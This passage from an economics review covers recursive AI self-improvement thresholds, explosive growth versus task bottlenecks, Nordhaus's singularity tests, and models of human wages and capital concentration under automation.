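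Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the condition for it. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot A$ the speed at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of the AI systems. An elasticity such as $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the percentage rise in $C$ caused by a 1% rise in $A$. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress keeps accelerating if

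$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because the easy discoveries come first. The second describes the new loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds better algorithms. If the first term is 0.5, growth gradually slows when the second is 0.4 and speeds up when it is 0.6. For the engineer who improves herself, the left-hand side is $2 - d$, so the condition is the same as $d < 1$.

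Historical studies by Davidson and others, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, suggest that the first term is also too small on its own for software. The outcome therefore depends on the AI loop. To estimate its strength, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and find that progress would sustain itself if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

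Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, and

$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09.$$

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a separate survey by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

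The conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on the other inputs. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary widely, and putting them into the same formula changes the threshold as follows.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

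At the bottom of the table, even a 9% gain would be enough. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, above every threshold in the table. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to increase as models improve. In a note published by METR (2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

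### Reasons the loop might stall

An acceleration in progress may not last. If training an AI requires two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, making that one a thousand times cheaper would almost halve the total cost. The other process would then account for nearly all of what remained. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will probably be much better at some parts of research than others. Improvements that a computer can check cheaply, such as faster code, should come before new designs that need a long and expensive trial.

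Computing power may also limit software progress. OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments. If good ideas are useless without experiments to test them, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The evidence on how easily labour can substitute for experiments is inconclusive.

A second difficulty is that many algorithmic improvements seem to work best in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, where $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms and $T$ is the computing power used for training. If $T$ stays at 100 while $A$ rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising $A$ further does nothing until someone builds more chips. In that case, a runaway project would have to buy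 hardware from the rest of the economy and wait for its suppliers, much as More argued in 1998. Researchers may also have found methods suited to large runs only because they expected computing power to keep growing.

The loop could also make AI better at AI research without making it much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration and think it more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then advance very quickly inside a laboratory while world output barely changed, which would break the connection that Christiano's test makes between the two. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Yudkowsky's view predicts slow economic effects of this kind before a takeoff, but so does the ordinary view that AI is less useful than its benchmark scores suggest.

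### The laboratories' own figures

Most evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its staff moving from chatbots that supplied short pieces of code to agents that write whole files. According to the company's figures, summarised in *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the Claude Code preview, and each person produces eight times as much code. Neither figure measures research progress. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which is half the increase in code and is itself a matter of opinion.

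Anthropic has also compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. The company reports that Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for models from 2025. This comparison bears more directly on the debate, because choosing what to try next is often called research taste. But it covers only individual decisions, and making those better may not lead to a better research programme.

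OpenAI has reported a steep rise in its researchers' use of AI. In a company chart described by Willison (2026), the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, which is about $150,000 a year at 250 working days. Willison's best guess is that the sharp rise in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. In July the company said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. This spending suggests that researchers find the tools useful, but it does not measure how much the agents speed up research.

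Outside forecasters were more cautious. In a METR study published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The forecasts predate most of the developments that the laboratories describe.

### Measuring the lead

The spending figures would be more useful if the companies published the share of their total research budget spent on running AI researchers. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models of research, their estimates imply that this share would have to be at least about half for progress to sustain itself. With their least favourable estimate, even the whole budget would not be enough. They also suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more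 progress their teams would make with twice as much of either.

These measurements would help show whether AI progress can sustain itself, but the location of the gains depends on something else. Suppose two laboratories have algorithms of efficiency $A_1$ and $A_2$. A 1% improvement in a laboratory's own algorithms speeds up its progress by $a$%, including every loop inside the company, and a 1% improvement in its rival's adds $b$% through publications, departing staff and imitation. Then

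$$\dot A_1 = A_1^{a} A_2^{b}, \qquad \dot A_2 = A_2^{a} A_1^{b}.$$

If the two laboratories are level, progress accelerates when $a + b > 1$. The leader's proportional advantage grows only when $a - 1 > b$. With $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.4$, the laboratories keep accelerating together, though neither could alone, and the follower catches up. This case matches Hanson's forecast. With $a = 1.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the leader pulls away at an increasing rate, as Yudkowsky expects.

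The laboratories' figures on code, computing and research decisions are relevant to $a$ but provide almost no information about $b$. Estimating $b$ would require tracking how quickly rivals match each efficiency gain and whether the leader's advantage grows as AI does more of the research.

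## Explosive growth or bottlenecks

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about who would get the gains from a takeoff, and both assumed the gains would be enormous. Economists have mostly argued about that assumption, because much of what people buy may depend on work that AI can't do.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), published two years before Davidson's takeoff model, asks whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. His summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, compares this with growth of about 3% a year since 1900. At 30%, the economy would double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold but count only growth above the highest output ever reached, which excludes a quick recovery from a disaster.

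### When an economy can buy more workers

Davidson builds on the work of others who explain the long acceleration of world output by a feedback loop between output, population and ideas. The loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. A machine that can do a worker's job would restore it, because a company can spend its revenue on more machines.

Erdil and Besiroglu work out how strong the loop has to be. Let $\beta$ be the percentage by which output rises when people increase everything that money can buy by 1%, with technology unchanged. Let $r$ be the percentage by which technology eventually rises when they increase research spending by 1%. Growth keeps accelerating if

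$$\beta + r > 1,$$

because a 1% increase in all inputs then raises output by more than 1%, which pays for a larger increase next time. They take $r$ to be about 0.32, from a study of how much harder it has become to find new ideas in the American economy. That leaves $\beta$ needing to exceed only 0.68.

The main version of Hanson's 1998 model has no such loop. He assumed diminishing returns and got his speedup from falling computer prices. But his exponents can be put into the newer formula. Before machine workers arrive, money can buy only ordinary capital and computers, whose exponents add up to 0.52. Adding the full 0.32 for research brings the total to 0.84, which is too low for growth to keep accelerating. Machine workers raise the total to 0.77 + 0.32, or 1.09, so if Hanson had included research, his economy would have accelerated even if computer prices had never fallen.

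It would have done so very slowly, though, because at 1.09 each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only about 6%. An economy growing at 4.3% would need around 30 doublings to reach 30%, and by then it would be about a billion times larger. Erdil and Besiroglu treat passing the threshold as enough for explosive growth. That seems too generous for an economy that only just passes it.

Their better argument for a high $\beta$ is that a second Earth with the same technology, people and equipment should produce as much as the first, so doubling every physical input should double output. If machines can supply all the labour and nothing else is scarce, then $\beta$ is 1. If machine workers were cheap enough, buying them could be enough to push growth past 30%, as in their model without technological progress.

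### When the slowest task sets the pace

The best-known opposing argument is in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. They start from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy. Tractors made food cheap, but people did not eat much more, so their spending moved to services that were harder to mechanise. Growth then depends on the industries that are essential and hard to improve.

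They describe output as a combination of tasks,

$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 X_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

Here $X_i$ is the amount of task $i$, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use about $\sigma$% more of it relative to the other. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and a task that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of spending. When $\sigma$ is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe, and the scarcest one limits output.

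Suppose that machines take over a fixed fraction $\theta$ of the remaining human tasks each year, and that this is the only source of progress. If investment keeps up, growth in their model settles at

$$g = \frac{\theta}{1 - \sigma}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.5 and $\theta$ at 1%, the economy grows by 2% a year. After two centuries machines do about 87% of all tasks, and growth is still 2%. The model is therefore consistent with the experience of the leading economies, where growth has not accelerated during 200 years of automation. Growth of 30% would require machines to take over about 13% of the remaining tasks every year.

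Slowly improving tasks may also be limiting growth more than before. Jones and Tonetti estimated in 2026 that machines have improved faster than workers within the same tasks. When tasks are complements, this gap shifts spending towards the tasks people still do.

### Ninety-nine tasks out of a hundred

Suppose people begin by dividing their time equally among all tasks. Machines then take over 99% of the tasks and do a thousand times as much of each as people did. What happens next depends on $\sigma$ and on whether the displaced workers can move into the last 1% of tasks. If they all can, there are a hundred times as many people on each remaining task. Output then rises by a factor of

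$$\left(0.99 \times 1000^{\rho} + 0.01 \times h^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $h$ is 1 if nobody moves and 100 if everyone does.

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | unchanged | 100 times higher |
| 0.2 (strong complements) | 3.2 times higher | 315 times higher |
| 0.5 | 91 times higher | 917 times higher |
| 0.8 (weak complements) | 835 times higher | 970 times higher |

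With weak complements, total output rises almost as much as the machines' own output, and the remaining human tasks hardly limit it. With strong complements, output ends up a hundred times higher if all workers move than if none do. If the change takes 20 years, it adds about 6% a year to growth when nobody moves and about 33% when everyone does, which is enough for explosive growth until the change is complete. Growth would then fall back, because the gain happens only once.

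Erdil and Besiroglu use this reasoning to argue that even partial automation could produce a burst of explosive growth. They assume that people can move freely between tasks and that machines do an unlimited amount of the automated ones. If people keep 10% of tasks and $\sigma$ is 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. They concede that machine labour would be far from unlimited at first. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware when they wrote could have run at most about 100 million human-equivalent workers, far fewer than the existing workforce.

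The table suggests that the last human jobs are a weaker bottleneck than they first appear, as long as displaced workers can learn them. A task that extra people cannot speed up would be a much stronger bottleneck. Aghion and colleagues give an example from physics. The fastest computer of 2016 did about $10^{11}$ times as many operations a second as a wartime code-breaking machine, but power stations have become only modestly more efficient over the same period, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. Economic growth did not accelerate despite the gain in computing.

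The need for physical work could also hold back growth. *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that Erdil expected AI to take about 40 years to automate every job that people can do remotely. The article adds that even this would probably not cause explosive growth on its own, because most jobs involve physical action.

### How output could become infinite

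Aghion and colleagues also worked out what a true singularity would require. If machines do every task in making goods, and technology keeps improving, growth accelerates without limit but output stays finite at any date. If machines also do every task in research, and past ideas make new ones easier to find, output can become infinite by a particular date.

With an elasticity of exactly 1, machines need not do everything. Let $a$ be the fraction of tasks that machines do in making goods and $b$ the fraction they do in research. If a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, the condition in their model becomes

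$$a + r\,b > 1,$$

with $r$ as before. This matches Erdil and Besiroglu's condition when money can buy everything that research needs. At an $r$ of 0.32, machines would have to do about 76% of tasks in both activities. With any elasticity below 1, they would have to do all of them.

This partial-automation result holds, but its published proof contains a mistake. In an annotated copy on his website, Charles Jones marks the last step as wrong and credits Phil Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof. He also links to a proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, which he calls elegant.

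Aghion and colleagues cite Vinge's 1993 essay and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the intelligence explosion, but not Hanson. They think Vinge appears to predict infinite output in a finite time. That reading is doubtful, because Vinge agreed at the 1998 symposium that "singularity" wrongly suggested something would become infinite. He was writing about minds that people could not understand, and such minds could exist in an economy growing at almost any rate.

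They also describe how very capable AI could slow growth. Suppose each innovation has two stages, and machines can do the first almost instantly but people have to do the second. If a better product replaces each new one almost at once, nobody earns enough from the second stage to do it, and growth dies away. They point out that this would not happen if machines could do both stages. Companies might also stop paying for the first stage once it became useless to them.

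### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, looked for early signs of a singularity in American data. Nordhaus (2015) was the first version of his paper, and Nordhaus (2021) the version published in a journal. The results described here are from the revision in between, Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and "information capital", which improves rapidly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, producers spend a growing share of their money on information capital, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, better computers eventually stop affecting the growth rate. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10% a year, growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. It passes 20% a year, his threshold for a singularity, when about 80% of income goes to capital.

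| Sign of an approaching singularity | American record | Nordhaus's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | close to 1, possibly on either side | ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeding up | peaked in the 1950s, about 1% a year in 2000–14 | negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive, reaching 80% around 2100 |
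| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | ratio falling slowly since 1960 | negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | rising, though the share of computers fell recently | positive, but more than a century away |
| Unmeasured computing gains appearing as productivity in other industries | no broad acceleration up to 2014 | negative |

Nordhaus also examined 89 categories of consumer spending going back to 1929. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to take slightly smaller shares of spending, as Baumol would have expected, but this lowered consumption growth by only about 0.1% a year. Communications and computing, as a group, took a larger share of spending even though their prices fell.

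Nordhaus lists Hanson's growth paper among his references. Hanson responded to an earlier draft of Nordhaus's paper in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that the evidence contradicted four of the draft's six predictions. He thought the paper set a good standard for others and asked whether anyone had a simple singularity model that fitted the data better.

His own model from 1998 was arguably a candidate. In its simplest version, growth, capital's share of income and the ratio of capital to output are all constant until the day a machine worker becomes worth building, so Nordhaus's tests would have found nothing even just before a tenfold speedup in growth. The tests therefore neither refute nor support the model. They are much better evidence against a gradual transition, in which ordinary computers slowly take over production.

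The elasticity estimate has a related problem, because Nordhaus measured how easily firms could replace workers with the equipment available at the time, and no equipment then could do most jobs. A machine that did exactly what an accountant does would be a perfect substitute for accountants, even if earlier office equipment was a poor one.

### What the two sides would have to measure

Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections to explosive growth, assuming that AI can do most or all human work. They found five unlikely to prevent it: regulation, scarce inputs, slow automation, unreliable AI and flawed statistics. They found the other four very unlikely to do so: harder research, a preference for human service, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and the limits of physics.

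Nine doubts can add up even if each is small. For illustration, if each of the five had a 10% chance of blocking explosive growth, each of the other four had a 3% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none did would be about 52%. The authors argue that the doubts overlap, so treating them as independent would overstate the chance that growth is blocked. They estimate that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI of that kind, and consider anything under 20% unreasonably low. By their account, Davidson had tentatively put the chance at 30%, also conditional on sufficiently advanced AI.

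**Substitution between tasks.** Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, while estimates in the studies Nordhaus reviewed run from about 0.7 to 1.25. Neither range directly measures how easily one task can substitute for another. The fraction of tasks left to people is even less certain. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that customers might insist on a human for 5% to 10% of tasks. With an elasticity of 0.7, output could still grow by a factor of a few thousand or more. In their least favourable case, AI is so unreliable that people have to keep a quarter of all tasks. With an elasticity of one third, output would then rise only eightfold, which over 20 years adds about 11% a year.

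The pace of automation matters as much as its extent. A 10,000-fold rise in output means average growth of 12% a year if it takes 80 years, and 30% if it takes 35. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is about the slowest plausible transition. They add that growth would probably come late, because automating each of the last tasks removes a bottleneck for all the others. If so, slow growth in the early years of automation would be weak evidence about growth in the final years.

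Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing. AI might be a much better fisherman, and it could probably absorb more existing knowledge than any human researcher, but it would not change what is in the pond. If good ideas become scarce faster than machine researchers become plentiful, the feedback loop between technology and growth weakens. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that an economy could still grow quickly by adding machine workers. They accept that this is harder if growth is measured only by human consumption, because each person would need far more goods and services. But they argue that, if materials allowed, most people could consume many times more without new inventions before reaching the standard of today's richest residents.

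**Energy, land and physical capital.** By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,100 times the power that people use, and built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If resource use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would exhaust the land in about 16 years and the sunlight in about 27. (Elsewhere in the review, they put human energy use at 0.01% of incoming sunlight, which would leave roughly ten times more room.) These limits would therefore allow explosive growth but end it within a generation unless efficiency improved. Nordhaus points out that the energy needed for one computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. There is much less room to save energy in smelting steel or heating a house.

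Factories also take time to build. China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, so explosive growth would require the whole world to grow twice as fast as China did at its peak. Erdil and Besiroglu think machine labour could help. They also made a cruder estimate from history. Since farming began, growth rates have risen by a factor of about 30 and one new bottleneck has appeared, slow human population growth. A standard rule for rare events then gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth rises tenfold. They think the true chance is well below 40%, but both that adjustment and the choice to count only one past bottleneck are judgements.

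**Regulation.** Erdil and Besiroglu expect limits on AI to work more like nuclear arms control than like the rules that restrict nuclear power. Arms control has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware would let more and more people train capable systems, so enforcement would need ever closer surveillance. Their historical example is England's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out of the country, and Parliament eventually repealed the laws.

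Those laws tried to stop other countries from copying a technology that English factories were free to use. Rules on use at home could affect growth differently. If a doctor has to approve every prescription that an AI writes, the economy can train more doctors, as when displaced workers move. But extra staff will not shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years.

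## Human wages and the ownership of capital

Explosive growth would not by itself give ordinary people an income. If cheap machine workers pushed wages below what a human needs to survive, people would have to live mostly off their assets.

### Hanson's condition

Hanson argued in 1994 that uploads would lower wages but raise total wealth, meaning the market value of everything that earns an income, including land, company shares and the uploads' own earning power. A larger total could make everyone better off, provided everyone had a claim on it. He imagined that most people held about the same fraction of their wealth in each kind of asset, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, and that uploads paid a large part of their wages to those firms. Most people would then gain more from their investments than they lost in pay, so they could stop working and still get richer.

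Uploads might refuse to repay their loans. Hanson thought lenders could turn away any family of copies in which one member had deliberately defaulted, or could lend to the family as a whole, if the law allowed it. The harder problem was that most people's wealth consists of their ability to work, which they can't easily sell. He wanted financial institutions that would let workers exchange part of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund, and he worried that tax laws encouraged people to put too much of their savings into houses. He advised readers to spread their assets across funds, property and other investments, or to save more if they couldn't. He gave the same advice for a world in which AI arrives before uploads.

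The interest rates in his 1998 growth model give a rough idea of how much saving might be enough. Replacing a $50,000 annual wage with interest takes about $833,000 at 6%, but only about $106,000 at the 47% that the model can reach with machine workers. The higher rate would not help someone with no savings, but someone with $10,000 could reach $106,000 in about six years by reinvesting all the interest, if they had something else to live on in the meantime.

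For people without enough assets, Hanson's fallback was to tax uploads and copies and give the money to those who would otherwise lose. He preferred this to a ban because total wealth would still grow faster than it would without uploads. But he admitted that governments would have trouble identifying the losers, and that political systems had often missed bargains that could benefit everyone. He expected some people to neglect diversifying and later demand that politicians fix their mistake. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on uploads might endanger peace between them and humans.

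### The dispute with James Hughes

The bioethicist James Hughes attacked the essay in his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, calling it a "dismal, elitist utopia" of unemployed humans and destitute uploads. Hanson came across the passage in March 2006 and objected on a transhumanist mailing list. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which Hughes edited, published their debate (Hanson and Hughes 2006).

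Hughes owned mutual funds but did not expect them to protect him. He thought unaccountable elites controlled political institutions and were content to let inequality grow. He wanted a basic income, a regular payment to everyone, and said he would welcome a plan to give mutual fund shares to people in rich and poor countries. He also favoured limits on copying and strong regulation to slow down an economy that doubled every couple of weeks.

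Hanson replied that he had never opposed redistribution, and had analysed a lightly regulated economy first because it was the simplest case. He agreed that the scenario was scary, and said that most humans would be unemployed in almost any world with cheap uploads. But he asked who should pay whom. Each copy of a popular upload has a very low income, though the copies as a group may be rich. Humans have much larger incomes than copies, but also need far more to survive. If copying is limited, the uploads who are never created have nothing at all. Hughes answered that "Rich to Poor will do nicely", which Hanson thought too vague to be a policy.

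Hanson and Hughes also argued about wage laws. Hanson imagined an upload who needs 10,000 workers when hardware costs $1 a year per worker and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. Obeying the law would cost him $1 million a year, but he could secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding them, and the copies would be unlikely to complain. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer capable of running an upload. Hanson guessed that regulation could raise uploads' wages at most tenfold, perhaps from $1 a year to $10. Hughes hoped that better technology would make enforcement cheaper, and thought voters should decide how much surveillance to accept. He agreed with Hanson that wage laws would need global governance.

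Hanson was right that Hughes had attributed views to him that aren't in the essay, such as rule by a wealthy upload elite. But Hughes had the stronger practical objection. He doubted that everyone would gain, even though Hanson had shown it was possible, and his reasons were close to the ones Hanson gave. The mutual fund proposal also avoids much of Hanson's puzzle about who counts as poor. If governments handed out the shares before the first upload existed, nobody would have to decide how to count copies, and existing owners or taxpayers would pay for the shares.

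### Caplan's version

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's fellow economist at George Mason, wrote on Econlib in 2011 that the two now almost completely agreed. Both expected wages to fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, because intelligent machines would be cheap, almost perfect substitutes for people. Humans would still consume much more than robots because they would own land, capital and vast numbers of robots. Caplan's slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who thought that growing populations make people richer.

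Hanson and Caplan still disagreed about whether the machines count as people. In the summary Caplan quotes, Hanson includes the machines among our descendants and says most of those descendants will live near subsistence. Caplan treats them as machines that serve people. He adds that if robots have no mental states, they don't consume wages any more than his toaster eats bread, and humanity has a very bright future. That argument is much less convincing for uploads, which reproduce human brains.

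Caplan also stated Hanson's claim more confidently, writing that humans will keep a high average standard of living where Hanson wrote that they "might well" do so. Even if the average is high, many people could have nothing. A reader called Khoth pointed out that wages would probably fall below what humans need, leaving those without capital in trouble. Another reader, Vladimir, argued that land rents would rise so far that anyone without enough land would struggle to afford a place to live.

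### A race between automation and investment

Hanson wrote at the end of the 2006 debate that economists had shown little interest in his formal models, and that he had been advised more such work would hurt his career. Economists have since developed their own models of the question.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, asked how wages would behave as machines took over harder and harder tasks. In their model one unit of capital can replace one worker in any automated task, and people do the rest. All tasks complement each other. Let $\Phi$ be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the amount of capital and $L$ the number of workers. Labour stays scarce, and workers earn more than machines, until

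$$\Phi = \frac{K}{K + L}.$$

Beyond that point, too few tasks that only humans can do remain to occupy everyone, so some people have to compete with machines, and all wages fall to what a unit of capital earns. With ten units of capital per worker, this happens when machines can do 91% of tasks. In one example with strongly complementary tasks, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of the work, then drop by about 85% before automation is complete.

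Investment, by contrast, tends to raise wages, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Long-run wages depend on whether automation or investment proceeds faster. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, Korinek and Suh's formulas give the following results with the values used in their simulations.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
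|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| more than 18% | none, after wages fall to what a machine earns |

Faster automation therefore raises wage growth up to a point and then reduces it. The limit of 18% depends on how productive machines are. Korinek and Suh assume that in a fully automated economy each unit of capital produces half its value a year. If it produced only 30% of its value, wages would collapse whenever automation exceeded 8% a year.

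The paper gives labour's share of income as approaching one in the middle of this range, when automation runs between 9% and 18% a year. This looks like a slip, because output then grows at 18%, faster than wages, so the share must approach zero. Workers could get richer every year while nearly all income went to the owners of capital.

Korinek and Suh also simulate specific scenarios. If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. Their starting values imply that wages end up about 64% lower than they began. In another simulation, a burst of automation causes wages to collapse, but a long tail of difficult tasks remains, and wages start growing again after about nine years because investment catches up. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarizes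 these scenarios and notes that wages may decline "even if full automation is never reached".

In Hanson's simplest 1998 model, wages keep falling along with computer prices. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines always cost the same amount of output, so wages fall to a floor and stay there. Wages in Hanson's model would also level off if computer prices stopped falling.

### Wages as the price of computation

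Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that people learn how to do every kind of work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes work that the economy must have more of to keep growing, such as producing energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, whose amount can stay fixed without holding growth back. Machines eventually do all the essential kinds, though people may work alongside them, because a fixed number of people could not keep up. A worker's value is then the computation she saves. If replicating the most demanding task she can do takes $C$ units of computing power, and each unit adds $A$ to output, her wage is

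$$w = A\,C.$$

People whose supplementary work has not been automated earn less than it would cost to have a machine do it, because at a higher wage employers would use the machine. Output keeps growing with computing power, but wages do not, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

This is very close to Hanson's principle that a worker earns what it costs to replace her, although Restrepo does not cite him. But in Hanson's model, machine workers multiply faster than factories and roads, so each one adds less output than the last and wages keep falling. Restrepo treats computing power, bundled with energy where the work is physical, as the only thing production needs besides people, so each additional unit adds the same amount of output and wages approach a constant.

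He also concludes that workers as a group cannot end up earning less than before AGI. He supposes that a representative 1% of workers move to a zone without AI, where they produce exactly what they did before AGI. If markets already arrange production as efficiently as possible, the move cannot raise total output. Those workers must therefore have been adding at least as much to output outside the zone as they produce inside it, and in a competitive market they earn what they add.

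The proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. In Hanson's economy, workers in the zone would also need factories and equipment, whose owners could earn 47% elsewhere instead of 6%. The workers could live as before only if they owned that capital, which is Hanson's ownership condition. Restrepo grants that competition for other scarce inputs, such as land, might lower wages, but he replies that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that we own land just as we own labour. Humanity as a whole does own the land, but tenants would not receive the rents.

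Individual workers can lose pay in any case. If computing power is the main obstacle to automation, Restrepo expects machines to take over tasks gradually and total wages to rise throughout. If the obstacle is missing algorithms, a breakthrough can automate a task at once. A worker's pay then drops suddenly when machines can do the last task that only people with her skills could do.

### Who owns the machines

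Once labour's share of income approaches zero, the distribution of income becomes almost the same as the distribution of capital. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra capital was of little use without more workers to operate it. As the rich accumulated capital, its returns therefore fell and wages rose. Machines that need no workers would remove this correction.

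Trammell and Patel's figures show that the United States is far from meeting Hanson's condition. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% own no shares. The poorer half of the population owns about 1% of the publicly traded shares that households hold. About half of this group's wealth is in property, mostly homes, which Trammell and Patel consider almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from automation. Hanson also worried about savings tied up in houses, though he recommended property as a way to diversify.

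Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. Trammell and Patel expect it to become even more unequal, because shares and private companies should gain more value than houses. They suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded for any country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

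If some families save more or earn higher returns, the wealth gap keeps widening, just as the more frugal of two upload lineages pulls ahead. Trammell and Patel predict that wealth will eventually concentrate among patient investors who started rich and roughly maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Hanson had reported in 1997 that natural selection leads to much the same investment rule.

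To prevent this, Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries. Without coordination, owners would invest elsewhere. An investor who sends all new investment abroad would take around a decade to have twice as much capital there as at home at a 5% return, but no more than a year at a 100% return. They admit that the tax would slow growth, which depends on saving in an automated economy.

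Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separated two claims in the essay: that labour's share will fall to zero, and that a global capital tax is then essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. He complained that the debate mixed together questions such as how easily machines replace workers, how returns differ between investors and who really pays a tax. The second claim does not follow from the first alone, because if people began with equal shares and saved alike, labour's share could vanish without much inequality. A reader of the original essay objected instead that AI systems would come to own the capital themselves.

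Extreme inequality also need not mean poverty. Suppose the poorer half of a country receives only 1% of its income, but the economy has grown a hundredfold with no change in population. That 1% equals the country's entire income today, so the poorer half would average twice today's average income. But people with no capital would still depend on wages, transfers or charity.

### When human wages could stay high

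These models all allow labour's share of income to vanish, but they differ on what happens to wages.

| Model | Machine's cost, measured in output | Human wages in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's simplest 1998 model | halves every two years | halve every two years |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | constant | fall to a floor |
| Restrepo | constant | approach a limit, with the total no lower than before AGI |
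| Trammell and Patel | not specified | could be very high |

Trammell and Patel clarified in January 2026 that people might still work for high pay in a fully automated economy. Their argument is about shares of income.

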